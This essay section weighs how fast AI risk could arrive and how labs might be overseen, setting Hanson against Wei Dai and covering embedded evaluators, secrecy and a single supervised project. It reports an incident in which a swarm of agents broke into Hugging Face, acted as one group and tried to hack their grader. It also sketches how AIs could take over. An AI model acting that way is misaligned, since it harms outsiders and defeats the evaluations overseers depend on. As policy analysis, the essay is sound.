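### A world of many similar AIs

The situation is very different if many companies sell AI of similar ability. Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, expects AIs to help and hurt people mostly through familiar roles, such as employer, supplier or soldier. Competition limits the harm in these roles today, since workers can change employers and each army has to consider the others. In his example, a taxi firm would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers.

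An AI that ran the whole firm could do more damage by ignoring the owners, but human managers sometimes ignore them too, and most of the loss falls on the owners. Hanson thinks liability insurance would be enough where bystanders could get hurt, as with cars.

If power is instead spread across many AIs, a company that builds a perfectly safe one does not make its competitors' systems any less dangerous. A single unsafe system doesn't settle the outcome if the others can contain it. Safety then depends on how most AIs behave and on whether they would really oppose each other.

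An incident in July 2026 casts some doubt on that last point. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Many AIs may therefore behave like a single actor, especially if they are copies of one model. The attack also hit a company that had no part in the agents' task, so one developer's loss of control can harm outsiders. But the economic damage was minimal, which fits Hanson's expectation that the rest of the world can cope with a rogue system of ordinary strength.

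### Whether foom is the main reason to start early

Hanson concluded in 2017 that society had only two good reasons to worry about AI risk so far in advance. One was local foom, and the other was a wish to keep all future generations under the present one's control. He thought such control would be very hard to achieve and not obviously worth pursuing, since every generation so far has lost control of the world to the next. Without either reason, he would leave the problem mostly to the developers, who don't want to lose control of their own systems. Early work on AI safety would therefore be much less valuable to society if local foom is unlikely.

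The cryptographer Wei Dai drafted a reply that August and later published it as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He gives four reasons that hold even if many AIs advance together:

- People's property rights may not survive once AIs are far more able than people.
- AI that shares human values may cost more to design and run, so it could struggle to catch up with AI that doesn't.
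- AIs could take over most of the economy slowly by their own standards but too fast for people to respond.
- Superintelligent AIs might change people's beliefs and values with very effective propaganda or arguments.

The second reason can matter even if safety slows growth only slightly. Suppose safe and unsafe AIs each start with half of the AI economy, and the safe half doubles 10% less often. When the unsafe half has doubled 20 times, the safe half has doubled 18 times and makes up only 20% of the total.

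Hanson answered in the comments that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time. He argued that money saved today will grow, and that people will know much more once there are signs of trouble. He wanted a few people to keep watch, but distrusted calls for more funding from those who would receive it. He also said AGI wasn't "remotely close", and called it crazy and extreme to predict a 15% chance that AI would make human labour obsolete within ten years.

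Several readers doubted that money can replace time. One guessed that a software project's output equals the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, ten programmers would achieve as much in three years as a thousand would in one. The same reader thought extra teams would help much more if the problem needed a single breakthrough that any small team might make.

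Another reader pointed out that the two scenarios would get very different amounts of funding. A gradual rise of AI gives people time to react, but only early work can help with a foom because it gives little warning. Suppose a warning would bring ten times as much money, making each extra dollar worth a tenth as much. Early money would then do more good aimed at foom if the chance of foom were above 1 in 11, or 9%. If donors could triple their money by waiting, the break-even point would rise to 23%.

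An estimate of 0.3% is far below either figure. It suggests that most safety work should assume many AIs of similar strength, but Wei Dai's reasons against delaying that work still apply. Hanson was right that people would learn more from real systems, and Amodei now makes a similar argument. He thinks slowing AI down in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He calls today's models a gold mine for this research, and thinks an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk. So even someone who agreed with Hanson about waiting in 2017 has good reason to think safety work should no longer wait.

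### What to keep secret and whom to watch

If one simple idea could give anyone with a few chips a decisive lead, publishing it would be reckless, because many teams could try it before anyone knew how to do so safely. But keeping it secret would give the discoverers exclusive access and leave nobody outside to notice their mistakes. If progress comes from many advances at many companies, secrecy has less benefit because others soon make the same discoveries, but it still hides risks from the public.

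A team could keep its method secret while disclosing what its system can do, which rules the system follows and who can change those rules. Governments would then have warning, but rivals would also learn that there was a method to find, so even this limited disclosure would probably shorten the team's lead.

Whom regulators would watch depends on how much computing power a breakthrough needs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The gaming GPU that Byrnes thinks could train an AGI would perform roughly 1/3,800 of that number in a year. If 100,000 projects used as much computing power as that GPU and one was dangerous, a check that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless projects would produce about a thousand false alarms, and regulators would have to look into many people's private work.

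Watching the large companies is much more practical. Only about 0.1 of the estimated 0.3 percentage points comes from independent organisations, so inspectors at the large companies could in principle see about two thirds of the risk. But they would have to look at systems the companies use internally. One proposed American framework relies on a mandatory government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluators couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The evaluation would also miss any system that its developer never released.

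*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If such a limit worked, it would stop a short lead at a regulated company from becoming a huge gap in ability. But it would also slow the rivals of any small team that the law didn't reach. Someone who expects the breakthrough to come from a few dozen chips therefore has less reason to support speed limits than someone who expects it to come from a giant data centre.

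### Whether evaluators inside laboratories would notice a hidden lead

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would examine models during training, report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

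By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. The models' architecture is off limits.

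Evaluators with this access could probably notice if a company's internal models were far better than its public ones. METR has shown that unreleased models accounted for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But without seeing the architecture, evaluators might not know whether a new idea caused the gap, or how long rivals would need to find it.

They would also need to know what other companies had. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets, but each evaluator would see inside only one laboratory at a time. Giving every laboratory's models the same tests and sending the results to one trusted body could solve this problem without revealing how the models worked.

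OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Another evaluator, Transluce, has six weeks and can't publicly share its findings on models that OpenAI uses only internally. No agreement covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge.

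*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* explains the retreat partly by noting that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. This is a serious problem for detecting local foom, because the decisive idea would be the company's most valuable intellectual property.

Employees could tell evaluators where to look, but they may be afraid to. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Financial ties could also compromise the evaluators. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic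 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Outside reviewers can be useful even with limited access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion about automated AI research. METR gave little weight to a staff survey the company had relied on, partly because the sample was too small. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

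If a company gave evaluators the access METR has at Anthropic, it would find it hard to hide a very large lead from them for long, though the public might not hear about the lead. A small team that never invited evaluators could hide its lead completely.

### The case for and against one supervised project

Some people who fear a race would prefer to put the most advanced AI in a single project under public supervision. Without close rivals, the project could hold back a system until it was safe. It would also give inspectors one place to watch and leave thieves fewer places to steal from. Bostrom counts an end to dangerous arms races among the advantages of a good singleton. He also thinks a singleton created in advance might share its benefits more fairly than one formed after a single state or group had gained a decisive lead.

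The main objection is that a single project would create the concentration of power that makes local foom dangerous. Its leaders would have exclusive access to the AI from the start. Supervisors could control the leaders at first, but if the AI became stronger than the supervisors' governments, this control could fail in the same way as the other checks. Without competing systems for comparison, the public would also find it harder to judge a developer's claim that nobody could make its system safer. Countries outside the project might well start their own, or try to stop it by force.

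Hanson would rather make large AI firms less dominant. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he lists policies that favour big technology companies, including regulation with fixed compliance costs. A rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would take 0.07% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $70 billion, but half if it were $100 million. Safety rules could therefore concentrate the industry by accident, unless they applied only to the largest developers.

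Competing projects could also agree on common safety standards and a slower pace, as Amodei proposes for companies in democratic countries. He warns that parts of such an agreement would be legally difficult without government support. The agreement would preserve rivals that could check each other, although any of them might cheat.

Fear of local foom is a weak reason to prefer a single project. A government that set one up for this reason alone would be concentrating control of AGI to avoid a risk of about 0.3%. The case for a single project is stronger for someone who thinks a race between several large projects is the greater danger, but only if its supervisors could still shut it down once its AI was more capable than they were.
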